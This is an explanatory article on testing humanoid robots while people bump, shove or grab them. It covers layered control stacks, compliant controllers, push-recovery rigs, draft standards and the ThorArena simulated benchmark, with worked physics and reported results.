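# Testing humanoid robots while people bump, shove and grab them

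## What physical interference does to a working humanoid

A humanoid robot has a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs in roughly human proportions, so that it can work in rooms and with tools designed for people. This puts it within reach of people, who may nudge it aside in a corridor, hold its arm, or take the object it was about to pick up. Physical interference is deliberate contact by a person, during a task, with the robot or the objects it is using. To test how a humanoid responds, researchers interfere with a real or simulated one and record whether it keeps working and whether it endangers anyone.

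The outcome depends heavily on software. A humanoid's control usually runs in layers, and each layer receives different information at a different speed.

### Three layers at three speeds

In many current humanoids, a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls movement. A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term VLA to a 2023 model named RT-2. Besides images and the instruction, most VLAs used for handling objects receive proprioception, the robot's reading of its own joints.

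These models are slow because they are large. The largest version of RT-2 produced actions one to three times a second (1–3 Hz), and OpenVLA, about an eighth as large, managed roughly six. A two-legged robot needs more frequent corrections to keep its balance. *Helix*, an announcement from the American humanoid maker Figure, says that networks that control movement directly are faster than VLMs but less general. Developers commonly use both, with a still faster controller underneath.

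*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement of three layers. System 2 is a VLM that interprets the scene and the instruction. System 1 is a learned model that produces movements. System 0 is the whole-body controller, a fast lower-level program that turns those movements into joint commands and keeps the robot balanced. *HomeBody* calls only System 1 the VLA, while Figure uses the name for its entire stack. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* gives the rates for one commercial robot. System 1 issues joint targets at 200 Hz, and System 0, a small network that receives joint readings and the motion of the robot's base but no camera input, sends motor commands at 1,000 Hz.

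*HumanoidArena* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark built around the Unitree G1, a humanoid common in research. In it, the upper model sends the controller forty numbers, which specify how the body should move, its height and orientation, targets for 29 joints, and an open-or-close command for each hand. None of them describes a cup, a person or a permissible force. Success also depended strongly on which controller was paired with the same kind of upper model, so a test result applies to the whole stack and not to the VLA alone.

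Some robots now work without a VLA. In HomeBody, GPT Astra, a general VLM from OpenAI, runs a G1 by calling ready-made skills for navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer. Each skill returns its outcome, and the VLM chooses the next one.

### Bumps, shoves and grabs

Three words cover most of what people do to a robot's body.

| | Duration | Force | What the person constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
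| Bump | Brief; over before the robot can react | Light | Nothing that lasts |
| Shove | Short | Strong enough to change the robot's momentum and threaten its balance | Where the robot's weight is heading, and so where its feet must go |
| Grab | As long as the person holds on | Light or strong, and variable | Where the held limb or object can move |

No fixed force separates a bump from a shove, because a push that a robot absorbs with both feet planted may topple it in mid-stride. How quickly the robot can react also depends on the control layer. A 50-millisecond tap lasts for fifty cycles of a 1,000 Hz controller, but it can start and end between two updates of a model that runs at 10 Hz.

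A grab differs in kind from a bump or a shove because the robot cannot step away from it. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), an analysis of the technical specification of that name for robots that work beside people, separates the short impact at the start of a contact from the sustained force that may follow. It also separates contacts in which the person's body part can recoil from those in which it cannot. That scheme describes what a robot does to a person, but it also fits the reverse case well, where stepping away is the robot's equivalent of recoiling.

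*Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (Lehmann, Rojik and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which a Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, moved through a crowd. Its contacts with people were impacts, pushes and clamps, and 70% involved the arms and hands. Those contacts were incidental, so the figure is only a rough guide to where people would grab a robot on purpose.

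Interfering with an object differs from interfering with the robot's body. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) distinguishes direct contact, contact through an object, and closeness without necessarily any contact. If someone slides a cup away before the robot reaches it, no force acts on the robot, so the whole-body controller has nothing to correct and only the cameras can detect the change. If someone shoves the robot from behind, the joints and balance sensors register it at once, but the cameras may show only the view moving suddenly.

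An accidental stumble into the robot and a deliberate push with the same force have the same effect on its balance, but the right response may differ. The robot in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) moved away from contacts that its network classified as accidental and gave way to those it classified as intentional, on the reasoning that intentional contact is a form of guidance. Not all deliberate contact is guidance, however. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) uses the term "robot abuse" for actions against robots that resemble aggression between people, from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) mentions research on children who bullied robots in shopping malls. A person who wants the robot to fail can push it repeatedly or wait until it has one foot in the air.

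Humanoids can also harm people who are only standing nearby. Prada (2026) reported such a case in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, and engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". An interference test would not have caught that hazard, but a test of whether a robot keeps clear of bystanders cannot replace one, because it would not catch a fall after a shove.

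### A pull on the forearm

Suppose a humanoid is carrying a cup of water across a kitchen when someone beside it grabs its forearm and pulls for a second and a half.

The whole-body controller is the first layer to register the pull, within milliseconds at Figure's rate and within about 20 milliseconds at the 50 Hz common in research on the G1. It cannot see the person, and when it has no force sensor, as is often the case, it has to infer the pull from the difference between the joints' actual and commanded positions. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers to do this in simulation, where a virtual spring tugged at the robot's torso and limbs. The controller received its last ten observations, covering a fifth of a second, but never the force itself. While the spring pulled, the training rewarded the controller for reducing the load and gave less weight to the task.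 The task regained its full weight once the spring let go.

Most controllers for general motion have no such training. Parsuram, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant GMT*, describe the leading ones as stiff: they treat the displaced forearm as an error and drive it back toward its target, with large forces if necessary. A stiff arm also passes the pull on to the torso and feet, and the robot may stumble toward the person or fall. Their own controller, C-GMT, gives way like a spring. For a pull $\mathbf{F}$ and a chosen stiffness $K$, the target position of the hand shifts from $\mathbf{p}_{\text{ref}}$ to

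$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{des}} = \mathbf{p}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\mathbf{F}}{K}$$

At a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter, a pull of 60 newtons (about the weight of a six-kilogram bag) moves the hand 20 centimeters. That is gentle on the person and good for balance, but it could easily empty a cup the robot is holding. The spring law doesn't determine whether a robot should yield when the cup contains hot coffee.

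Letting go of the arm is also risky. In CompliantBot's motion-tracking version, the planned motion keeps advancing during the pull, so after a second and a half the arm has to catch up. If it does so quickly while the person is still leaning in, it hits them.

System 1 has richer information. On Figure's robot it receives images from head and palm cameras and readings from fingertips that detect a force of three grams, so it could in principle register a slipping cup and tighten the grip. A model with HumanoidArena's open-or-close hand command cannot tighten its grip gradually. Physical interference also degrades the camera images. The head camera swings as the robot catches its balance, and the person's hand or sleeve may cover the wrist camera. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, cut camera feeds during simulated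 kitchen tasks and found that losing one wrist camera could reduce performance more than losing both wider-view cameras. Kadam and Parsa note that most VLAs use only the current observation, so once the person lets go, such a model receives an image from an odd posture and no record of how the robot got there.

System 2 updates the most slowly, which is usually enough. *Leap-VLA* (2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene changes about once a second, while contact calls for a response at 20–50 Hz. System 2 typically fails by continuing with an outdated subtask, such as "carry the cup to the table" when the cup is already on the floor. In a system like HomeBody, the VLM makes its next decision from the outcome that the skill reports, so the skill and the controller have to absorb the pull by themselves.

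Parsuram and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, an open VLA from Nvidia, to make a G1 walk to a box and lift it, once with SONIC, a stiff controller, and once with C-GMT. Neither VLA's training included pulls. They ran 50 trials per condition from the same starting states. In the 60-newton trial illustrated in the paper, the force acted on the right hand for 1.5 seconds.

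| Pull | Boxes lifted with SONIC | Boxes lifted with C-GMT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 20 N, close to the table | 34 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| 40 N, close to the table | 30 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| 60 N, early in the walk | 28 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Two systems that look identical when left alone perform differently when the robot is pulled, which is the best argument for testing with interference. In the illustrated trial, SONIC's robot stumbled forward and knocked the box out of place, and the VLA never recovered. Timing seems to matter as well as strength. C-GMT's robot did slightly better against the hardest pull, which came early, than against the weakest, which came when it had little room left to correct its course.

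However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of yielding, because C-GMT is built on a version of SONIC that had extra training against loads on the hands. Some of the gain may come from that added robustness. The demonstrations came from a procedural generator, which suggests the trial was run in simulation, not on hardware. The robot was also pulled during its approach, before it held anything it could drop, and there was no person it could hit.

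### Movements chosen from an old picture

A VLA rarely outputs one movement at a time. From the images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the joint readings $q_t$ at one moment, it predicts a chunk of $H$ future actions:

$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}] \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

Chunks make motion smoother and require fewer runs of a slow model. The cost is that the whole chunk rests on a single observation, so the robot may carry it out after the physical situation has changed, a problem that *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) sets out to address. The delay is easy to work out. If the model needs $L$ seconds to compute and the robot then executes $s$ actions at $f$ per second, the last of them follows a picture that is

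$$L + \frac{s-1}{f}$$

seconds old. GR00T N1, an earlier model in Nvidia's line, takes 64 milliseconds to compute 16 actions and runs them at 120 Hz, which gives about 0.19 seconds. With a chunk of 25 actions at 25 Hz, the figure is nearly a full second plus the computing time. Most of the pull on the forearm could come and go while the arm was still following a plan from before anyone touched it.

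Looking more often helps only under certain conditions. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested one VLA, π0.5, in simulation and on a table-mounted arm that had to catch up with moving cups, cans and cubes. Predicting about one second ahead worked best in simulation. On a conveyor belt, policies that stopped after every ten actions to wait for the next chunk of actions succeeded in 20% of trials, against 60–75% for methods that computed the next chunk while the arm kept moving. But one version of the model barely moved the arm at the start of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and the arm made no progress. The tests on the real arm used 15 to 20 trials per setting. The experiments disturbed the object, not the robot, so they apply directly to someone taking a cup away but only by analogy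 to someone pulling the robot's forearm.

Larger models make the delay worse. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, found in simulation that the control rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 Hz as the VLM grew from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When they let the part that produces movements run at its own rate, with its own fresh camera input, the control rate stayed at 20 Hz. On a real humanoid, the split system completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, compared with 16 for the ordinary system. A rate of 20 Hz only just reaches the range that *Leap-VLA* gives for contact.

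Keeping motion smooth can also slow a robot's response. Kadam and Parsa describe real-time chunking, which keeps fixed the actions that will run before the next chunk of actions is ready and fits the new chunk to the remainder of the old one. This prevents jerks in normal work, but after a pull it presumably also ties the robot's next movement to a plan that the pull has made obsolete.

### Three separate questions

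Whether a humanoid stays upright when pushed depends mostly on its whole-body controller. A robot can pass a test of balance even if it stands still afterward and never resumes its work. A fall also endangers people, since the robot may land on whoever pushed it.

**Did it finish the task?** Recovery means returning to the task after a disturbance and completing it, not just regaining balance. A protective stop (an automatic halt by a safety function) may leave the robot upright and the person unhurt, but the cup it was carrying undelivered. Parsuram and colleagues' table shows only whether the robot finished the task, so a failed trial could be a fall or a robot left standing in front of a box it could no longer pick up.

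A trial is a safe success only if the robot completes the task without falling or making harmful contact with a person. The robot's own record of the trial isn't enough to determine whether contact was harmful, because the severity of an injury depends on the person's body as well as the robot's. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists the relevant factors as the size, rate and duration of the load, the shape of the contact, the part of the body hit, and the person's ability to recoil. For example, a robot's forearm swinging back at a given speed does more damage to someone with their back against a counter than to someone who can step away.

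## Pushing robots with a measured force

Balance is the easiest of these outcomes to test on a real robot. A machine delivers a push of known size, and the robot either falls or stays up. Deciding how to measure the size of a push is harder, because two pushes with the same measured size can differ greatly in how hard they are for a robot to withstand.

### What a push does to a robot

The usual measure is impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. It equals the change in momentum that the push causes:

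$$J = F\,\Delta t = m\,\Delta v$$

An impulse of 10 newton-seconds (N·s) changes the speed of a 35 kg robot, about the mass of a Unitree G1, by 0.29 meters per second.

To work out whether the robot has to step, engineers often use the linear inverted pendulum, one of the simplified models that *Grounding the three dimensional divergent component of motion* (2026) lists as common in planning robot motion. It treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height $h$ on a weightless leg. After a sudden push, the model comes to rest if it places its foot at a distance

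$$d = \Delta v\,\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

from the point beneath its center of mass. Pratt, Carff and colleagues named this spot the capture point in 2006. With the center of mass 0.7 meters up, the 35 kg robot has to put its foot about 7.6 centimeters away. If its foot already covers that spot, it can stop by pressing down with its toes. Otherwise it has to step, and if it steps too short it keeps toppling.

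That calculation assumes an instantaneous push. The same 10 N·s can come from 200 newtons for 0.05 seconds or from 20 newtons for half a second. A robot can cancel a steady force at the height of its center of mass by shifting the pressure under its feet by $Fh/(mg)$ in the direction of the push. The pendulum model gives these figures for the two cases:

| | 200 N for 0.05 s | 20 N for 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
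| Impulse | 10 N·s | 10 N·s |
| Shift in foot pressure that cancels the push | 41 cm | 4 cm |
| Stepping distance if the robot does nothing until the push ends | 8 cm | 22 cm |

No ordinary humanoid foot reaches 41 centimeters ahead, so the robot cannot fully resist the short 200-newton blow. The blow therefore tests how the robot recovers after contact, since a 50 Hz controller can update only two or three times while it lasts. The long 20-newton push mostly tests the robot's response during contact. A robot that reacts quickly can lean into the push without stepping, but one that reacts slowly ends up worse off than after the blow, because gravity adds to the push as the body tips.

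### A bottle of sand on a rope

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, includes a push test in its Humanoid League, where robots play soccer. RoboCup Humanoid League's *RC HL 2024 Rules* (2024) describe a cheap, simple apparatus. A cushioned plastic bottle, partly filled with sand, hangs from a frame on a rope 1.5 to 2 meters long. It swings into an adult-size robot at the height of the robot's center of mass. Teams start with a 3 kg bottle and can move up to 5 or 10 kg after a full success. They also choose how far back the bottle starts.

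The robot walks on the spot and takes three pushes: one from the front, one from behind, and one from either of those directions. It absorbs a push if, in the referee's judgment, it returns to a stable walking cycle. Three absorbed pushes make a full success and two a partial one. Nobody measures the force. Instead, the height $H$ through which the bottle falls determines its speed, and the ranking combines this with the masses and heights involved:

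$$M = \sqrt{\frac{H}{h_c}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_R} \cdot \frac{h_i}{h_c}$$

Here $m_B$ and $m_R$ are the masses of the bottle and the robot, $h_c$ is the height of the robot's center of mass, and $h_i$ is the height of the impact. The formula fits the pendulum model well. If the bottle hits at the center of mass and stops on impact, $M$ is proportional to the stepping distance divided by the height of the center of mass, so robots of different sizes compete fairly. The 2019 ranking used only the distance of the swing (*RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo*, 2019), which favored heavy robots.

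NimbRo, a team from the University of Bonn, has published most of the available results. In 2017, its robot used exactly the same gait as in its soccer matches, as *Grown-up NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2017 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2018) reports. The 2018 result comes from *NimbRo Robots Winning RoboCup 2018 Humanoid AdultSize Soccer Competitions* (2019), and the 2023 results from *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024). The momentum of each bottle follows from the geometry:

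| Year | Bottle | Pulled back | Momentum at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 kg | 70 cm | 4.7–5.5 N·s |
| 2018 | 3 kg | 90 cm | 7.3 N·s |
| 2023 | 5 kg | 90 cm | 10.2–12.1 N·s |
| 2023 | 10 kg | 40 cm | 8.9–10.3 N·s |

The ranges cover the rope lengths that the 2024 rules allow. For 2018, *NimbRo-OP2X* (2020) gives a rope length of 1.5 meters but a swing of 80 centimeters, which would lower the momentum to 6.4 N·s. The 5 kg result won the 2023 challenge with more than twice the runner-up's score. The 10 kg bottle weighed more than half as much as the robot but carried no more momentum, because it started closer.

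These scores are best attempts. A team picks its own settings and can retry as often as it likes within the 25 minutes allowed for all the technical challenges. Three pushes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that falls after 63% of pushes will still stay up through three in a row about one time in twenty.

Tests with a swinging weight can also measure how long a robot takes to recover. In *FRASA* (2024), researchers hit a humanoid with a 0.9 kg weight carrying 4 to 7.3 joules, enough to cause anything from a mild disturbance to a certain fall. They then timed how long the robot took to return to a stable position near its target posture. This measure suits a robot that can get up by itself, but it doesn't account for the harm done if the robot falls on someone.

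### A pendulum with its own sensors

EUROBENCH, a European project to benchmark walking robots and exoskeletons, funded a more elaborate machine. *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots* (2023) describes a motor-driven pendulum with a force sensor at its tip and a clutch that disconnects the motor so the pendulum can swing freely into the robot. Operators can change its height, length and mass to suit the robot. The machine records force, torque and position 10,000 times a second. All measurements come from the test bench, because robots carry different sensors.

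The researchers described each impact by its energy and impulse, which they could set independently because a heavy, slow pendulum and a light, fast one can have equal momentum but different energy. They had first planned to use energy and peak force, assuming that every contact lasted equally long, but trials on a dummy showed that the energy changed the duration of the contact, and so the peak force as well. They measured the impulse by comparing the pendulum's speed before and after the hit, since the exact end of a contact is hard to identify in the force data. The measured impulses averaged 0.59 of what their rigid-body calculation predicted. The RoboCup figures above come from a similar calculation, so they may overstate what the robots received.

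The researchers tested Alter-Ego, which has a humanlike upper body on two wheels and balances much like a Segway. The pendulum hit the center of its chest, 80 centimeters up. They ran every condition ten times, or 1,120 runs over about four days, and counted a run as a success if the robot did not fall.

| Type of push | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single impact | 410 | A region of impulse and energy beyond which the robot fell |
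| Back-and-forth movement of a set distance | 260 | Fast movements were more destabilizing than large ones |
| Back-and-forth force of a set strength | 430 | Slow oscillations were more destabilizing than fast ones |
| Steady advance at 1.5 cm per second | 10 | No falls |
| Force rising by 1 N per second | 10 | No falls |

Raising the frequency had opposite effects in the two back-and-forth tests. When the pendulum has to cover a fixed distance, a higher frequency makes the shove faster and stronger, but when the force is fixed, it turns the push into a vibration that the robot's inertia filters out. Including both tests is useful because either one alone would have given a misleading idea of which frequencies are dangerous.

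The two slow tests ended without a fall because Alter-Ego rolled away, which a legged robot cannot do. For robots that can step, the protocol instead records the force or displacement at which stepping starts. Alter-Ego cannot roll sideways, and in side impacts it stayed rigid until the blow was strong enough to break it, so the researchers abandoned those tests. The experiment shows that the pushing machine works, but it provides little evidence of how a two-legged humanoid would do.

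Ten runs per condition are far better than three, but luck can still affect the results. A robot that falls in 26% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing ten runs without falling.

### A ram from crash research

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) tested Digit, a two-legged humanoid made by Agility Robotics. They considered pendulums too limited for large or moving robots, because gravity and the setup restrict how fast a pendulum can swing. Instead they used a linear impactor, a machine that injury researchers use to test crash dummies and hockey helmets. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line, and the air pressure sets the ram's speed to within 0.1 meters per second.

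Digit walked on the spot while the ram struck it from the front, 99 centimeters above the floor, with foam on both surfaces. The team started at a pressure of about 50 pounds per square inch, raised it to at most 95, and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. They recorded 36 impacts across three controllers: 13 on one based on a simplified model of walking, 9 on a partly learned one, and 14 on an older version of Agility's own controller. A loose tether kept Digit from hitting the floor, so the researchers identified falls by watching the robot and then checking its motion data.

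The model-based controller was rated best. It withstood a momentum of 26.4 N·s, about the same as the average straight punch from an Olympic boxer. The comparison is rough because the padded ram used in the test differs from a boxing glove.

The hardest hit a robot survives is a poor summary of its controller. Agility's controller fell at an impact speed of 3.89 meters per second but recovered at 4.23, an impulse of 27.1 N·s, which is more than the figure for the supposedly better controller. The partly learned one recovered at 3.214 and fell at 3.216. Weng and colleagues did not look for the cause. One likely cause is the position of the feet at impact, which the test did not control. A laboratory would do better to report how often the robot falls at each level of impact.

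The study also explains why tests are fairer when they set the ram's momentum rather than its force. The ram slowed down faster against Agility's controller than against the model-based one, especially at high speeds. For the same loss of momentum, a quicker stop means a larger average force, so the force depends partly on how the robot moves and gives way. A laboratory can fix the momentum in advance, but it should also record the force over time, because the same ram produces different forces with different controllers.

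### Slow progress toward a standard

In June 2023, the American standards organization ASTM International opened a work item, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), with Weng as technical contact. ASTM said it did so because no standard existed. As of September 2025, the draft was still the only item listed for ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, which had no active standards.

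Researchers are already using the draft. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) analyzed tests in which a swinging pendulum hit a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They measured how far the robot had moved and turned once it was stable again. This is more informative than a pass-or-fail result, since a robot can stay upright and still end up facing away from its work.

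Their main contribution is a method for estimating a robot's average performance from few real trials. Before each trial, it uses a set of simulators to bet on the outcome, and the winnings count as evidence against wrong estimates of that average. Only real results settle the bets, so a bad simulator makes the final estimate less precise but not invalid. Across their experiments, the method narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 10% with up to ten trials and by about 32% with up to 30, so testers still need a few dozen real pushes.

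*Benchmarking Robot Force Control Capabilities* (Falco, Marvel and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word "disturbance" in a different sense. Two robot arms pressed a tool against a surface and slid it over slopes, which were the disturbance. The score was how far the pressing force strayed from its target over 32 repetitions. One arm stayed within 2 newtons of a 35-newton target. The other missed a 25-newton target by about 16 to 18 newtons and sometimes lost contact with the surface. The report also lists a metric for limiting the force on objects or humans, but includes no test of it. The measuring method carries over to humanoids. A separate force sensor sat under the workpiece, so the score did not depend on the arm's own readings.

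In April 2026 NIST proposed the *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. It covers the minimum that a buyer should expect of a commercial humanoid: moving around, handling objects, doing both at once, working in confined spaces, and simple reasoning. RoboHorizon's *NIST Unveils New Benchmark to See if Humanoid Robots Are Actually Useful* (2026) lists tasks such as climbing stairs, turning knobs and carrying a tote through a doorway. Neither description includes a push, a grab or any other disturbance by a person. The design was still open, and NIST asked manufacturers and researchers whether other tasks would exercise whole-body control better. The tote task would be a natural place to add a shove.

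Other new standards also focus on undisturbed work. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), in 北京日报 (*Beijing Daily*), reports that they require robots to grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts and to update their body readings at least 200 times a second. The article mentions no push test. ASTM has proposed a practice for disturbing the workpiece of a mobile robot arm, prompted by problems such as heavy equipment passing nearby. That is closer to someone moving the robot's cup, but the disturbance is accidental rather than deliberate.

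### The same push every time, or a person who picks the moment

The case for using machines to push robots is strong. Weng and colleagues list the alternatives researchers have used for decades, including hands, feet, hockey sticks and yoga balls, none of which allows a fair comparison between two robots. If one robot survives a kick and another does not, the second kick may just have been harder.

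Using a machine to push the robot removes much of what makes a person difficult to deal with. Weng and colleagues let the timing of the hit vary because they argue that it would be unfair to make a robot take it at a particular point in its step. That is reasonable for comparing controllers but too lenient for testing deliberate interference, because a person can pick the worst moment. A laboratory could keep the machine but trigger it at chosen points in the step, then report the worst result alongside the average.

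Where a push lands matters as much as its timing. The machines hit the chest, the hips or the height of the center of mass, which keeps the physics simple. People also push shoulders and pull arms, and an off-center push twists the robot as well as moving it. A hand can also stay in contact and follow the robot as it gives way, which a bottle or a ram cannot do. EUROBENCH's force-controlled pendulum is the closest to a hand because it touches the robot throughout the run, but it follows a fixed pattern. Its designers listed irregular forces, like those from a person working with the robot, as future work.

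Some methods partly combine realism with measurement. Researchers who study human balance sometimes push volunteers with a hand-held device that records the force, so a person still chooses when to push. Others record forces from people and replay them in simulation, as ThorArena does. For now, safety measures in the physical tests limit realism further. *Dysturbance* (Monteleone, Negrello and colleagues, 2020) required an enclosed space that no operator could enter, and the finished EUROBENCH machine locks its doors while the pendulum moves. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent the test from showing whether a recovering robot would step on or strike the person who pushed it.

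The largest omission in these tests is that the robots had no task to do. Digit and the RoboCup robots walked on the spot, and Alter-Ego balanced with its arms at rest. None of them carried an object or ran a VLA that had to resume its work after a push. Balance scores are also a weak guide to how a robot would handle such a task. The strongest pull in the G1 experiment by Parsuram and colleagues amounted to 90 N·s, more than three times the momentum of the hardest hits on Digit, yet the robot with the yielding controller still lifted the box in most trials.

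## ThorArena: recorded forces replayed on simulated humanoids

*ThorArena* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that applies forces to a humanoid while it performs a task. The researchers measured the forces on people's hands as they pushed, pulled and carried things, then applied those forces to the hands of a simulated humanoid copying the same movements. The benchmark tests only the whole-body controller, with no VLA above it.

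### From a person's hands to a robot's

Yu and colleagues recorded six tasks 60 times each, for 360 recordings in all. The tasks were wiping a table, lifting a water container, lowering one, pulling a chair, pushing a chair, and carrying a load with a partner. The person doing the task wore a virtual-reality headset and body trackers, which captured whole-body motion. Each hand held the object through a 3D-printed hook with a sensor that recorded the size and direction of the force.

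Motion data without forces is far more plentiful. The public part alone of the motion-capture collection for SONIC, the stiff controller in the pulling experiment on the G1, holds 142,220 sequences from 522 performers (*SONIC*, 2025). But the people in such collections usually carry nothing (Harithas, Yu and colleagues, *BRACE*, 2026), so the data leaves out both the forces of real work and the way a body braces against them.

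To replay a recording, software fits the person's motion to the robot's proportions. The controller then tries to reproduce that motion in simulation while the simulator applies the recorded force to each hand at the matching moment and at full strength. A second run repeats the motion without the forces. The difference between these paired trials is the effect of the forces.

### One score for posture and survival

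The main result is the Force-Aware Tracking Score (FATS). It starts from the average distance between points on the robot's body and the places where the motion says they should be. The benchmark sorts the moments of each run into three groups by the total force on the hands, with the dividing lines at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. It then combines the errors in the three groups, giving the most weight to the moments of greatest force:

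$$E = \sqrt{0.2\,E_{\text{low}}^2 + 0.3\,E_{\text{mid}}^2 + 0.5\,E_{\text{high}}^2}$$

The score for one run is

$$S = 100\,e^{-E/0.15}\cdot s, \qquad s = \min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)$$

where $E$ is in meters, $T$ is how long the robot lasted, and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the full motion. FATS is the average of $S$ over all runs. A robot with an error of 0.03 meters scores about 82 if it completes the motion. If it falls three quarters of the way through, the survival factor $s$ is 0.75 and the score drops to about 61.

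A robot that stayed upright for the whole run with an error of 7.3 centimeters would also score 61. For someone standing next to the robot, the two results are very different, because one is poor posture and the other is a fall. A fall near the end of a run barely lowers the score. Anyone using FATS to judge safety should therefore also look at survival, which Yu and colleagues report separately.

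The score also ignores where the robot ends up. Before measuring the error, the benchmark moves the target pose to the robot's current position, so a robot that slides half a meter sideways in the correct pose loses no points, even though it would miss a cup it was reaching for. Yu and colleagues treat this drift as a separate measurement.

### Four controllers, with and without force

The benchmark compared Thor2, a controller trained to cope with forces, with three general controllers: SONIC, TWIST2 and GMT. (GMT is a different system from C-GMT, the yielding controller described earlier.)

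| | Thor2 | TWIST2 | GMT | SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATS without force | 84.3 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| FATS with force | 81.7 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| FATS for chair pushing, with force | 76.9 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Average share of the run survived, with force | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Error at low force | 27.8 mm | 37.5 mm | 37.8 mm | 43.9 mm |
| Error at high force | 33.8 mm | 40.7 mm | 42.4 mm | 54.1 mm |

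Without force, almost every robot finishes the motion, and the best controller is only six points ahead of the worst. Applying force widens the gap to nearly twelve points. The G1 pulling experiment showed the same pattern.

There are reasons for some caution about Thor2's win. Thor2 comes from the same institute as the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues trained it on data they collected for the benchmark. They do not say whether the test used recordings from Thor2's training data. About half of Thor2's lead over TWIST2 also comes from a single task, chair pushing.

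Chair pushing was by far the hardest task for the other three controllers, whose robots lasted on average only 73–81% of the run. Yu and colleagues explain that pushing produces a sustained horizontal force, which threatens balance, whereas a water container mostly pulls the arms down. A formula from Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thor*, an earlier controller from the same institute, shows how large the difference is. To balance a steady force $F$ on its hands, a robot of mass $m$ has to shift its center of mass by roughly

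$$d = \frac{F z}{m g} \;\text{ (horizontal force)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad d = \frac{F x}{m g} \;\text{ (vertical load)}$$

where $z$ is the height of the hands and $x$ is how far they are in front of the feet. For a 35 kg robot with its hands 80 centimeters up and 25 centimeters forward, a horizontal force of 40 newtons requires a shift of 9 centimeters. The same force straight down requires only 3.

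That can't be the whole explanation, because pulling a chair also involves a horizontal force, and the same three controllers scored 65 to 68 on it. Direction may matter, because a chair that resists a push drives the robot backward, and a foot usually extends less far behind the ankle than in front of it.

SONIC's results are the hardest to interpret. The robot lasted longer on average with SONIC than with TWIST2 or GMT, but it also had the largest errors, especially in the upper body, where forces raised the error from 35 to 55 millimeters. Yu and colleagues conclude that SONIC yields to the force to keep its balance, and note that it had the smallest increase in power use under high force. But TWIST2's increase was nearly the same (1.23 times against 1.22), and it tracked the motion much better. Parsuram and colleagues, however, classed it as stiff. We can't tell from an error in the arm's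 position whether the arm gave way or was too weak to hold its place.

ThorArena also reports a robustness ratio, which is the error at low force divided by the error at high force. A ratio of 1 means that stronger forces do not worsen tracking. TWIST2 has the best ratio, 0.91, and Thor2 the worst, 0.81, even though Thor2 is more accurate at high force than TWIST2 is at low force. The ratio does not depend on the size of the error, so a controller that was always ten centimeters off would have a perfect ratio. Falls may also inflate the ratio, since a robot that falls during a strong push adds no more high-force errors.

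### Handling a chair and being grabbed

A robot can prepare more easily for forces from handling objects than for interference. A person leans into a heavy chair before pushing it. The robot copies this recorded lean, so it is already in a suitable posture when the force arrives. It has no such chance to prepare before someone grabs its arm.

The replayed force also does not respond to anything the robot does. If a robot steps toward a person who is pulling its wrist, the pull will usually slacken. In ThorArena, the pull keeps its recorded strength, and its direction turns with the robot's hand. The virtual spring that Li and colleagues used to train CompliantBot is more responsive. It pulls a point on the robot's body, at position $\mathbf{x}$, toward a fixed center $\mathbf{x}_c$:

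$$\mathbf{F} = k(\mathbf{x}_c - \mathbf{x}), \qquad |\mathbf{F}| \le F_{\max}$$

Below the maximum force, moving toward the center reduces the pull and resisting increases it, which is closer to what happens when a person holds on.

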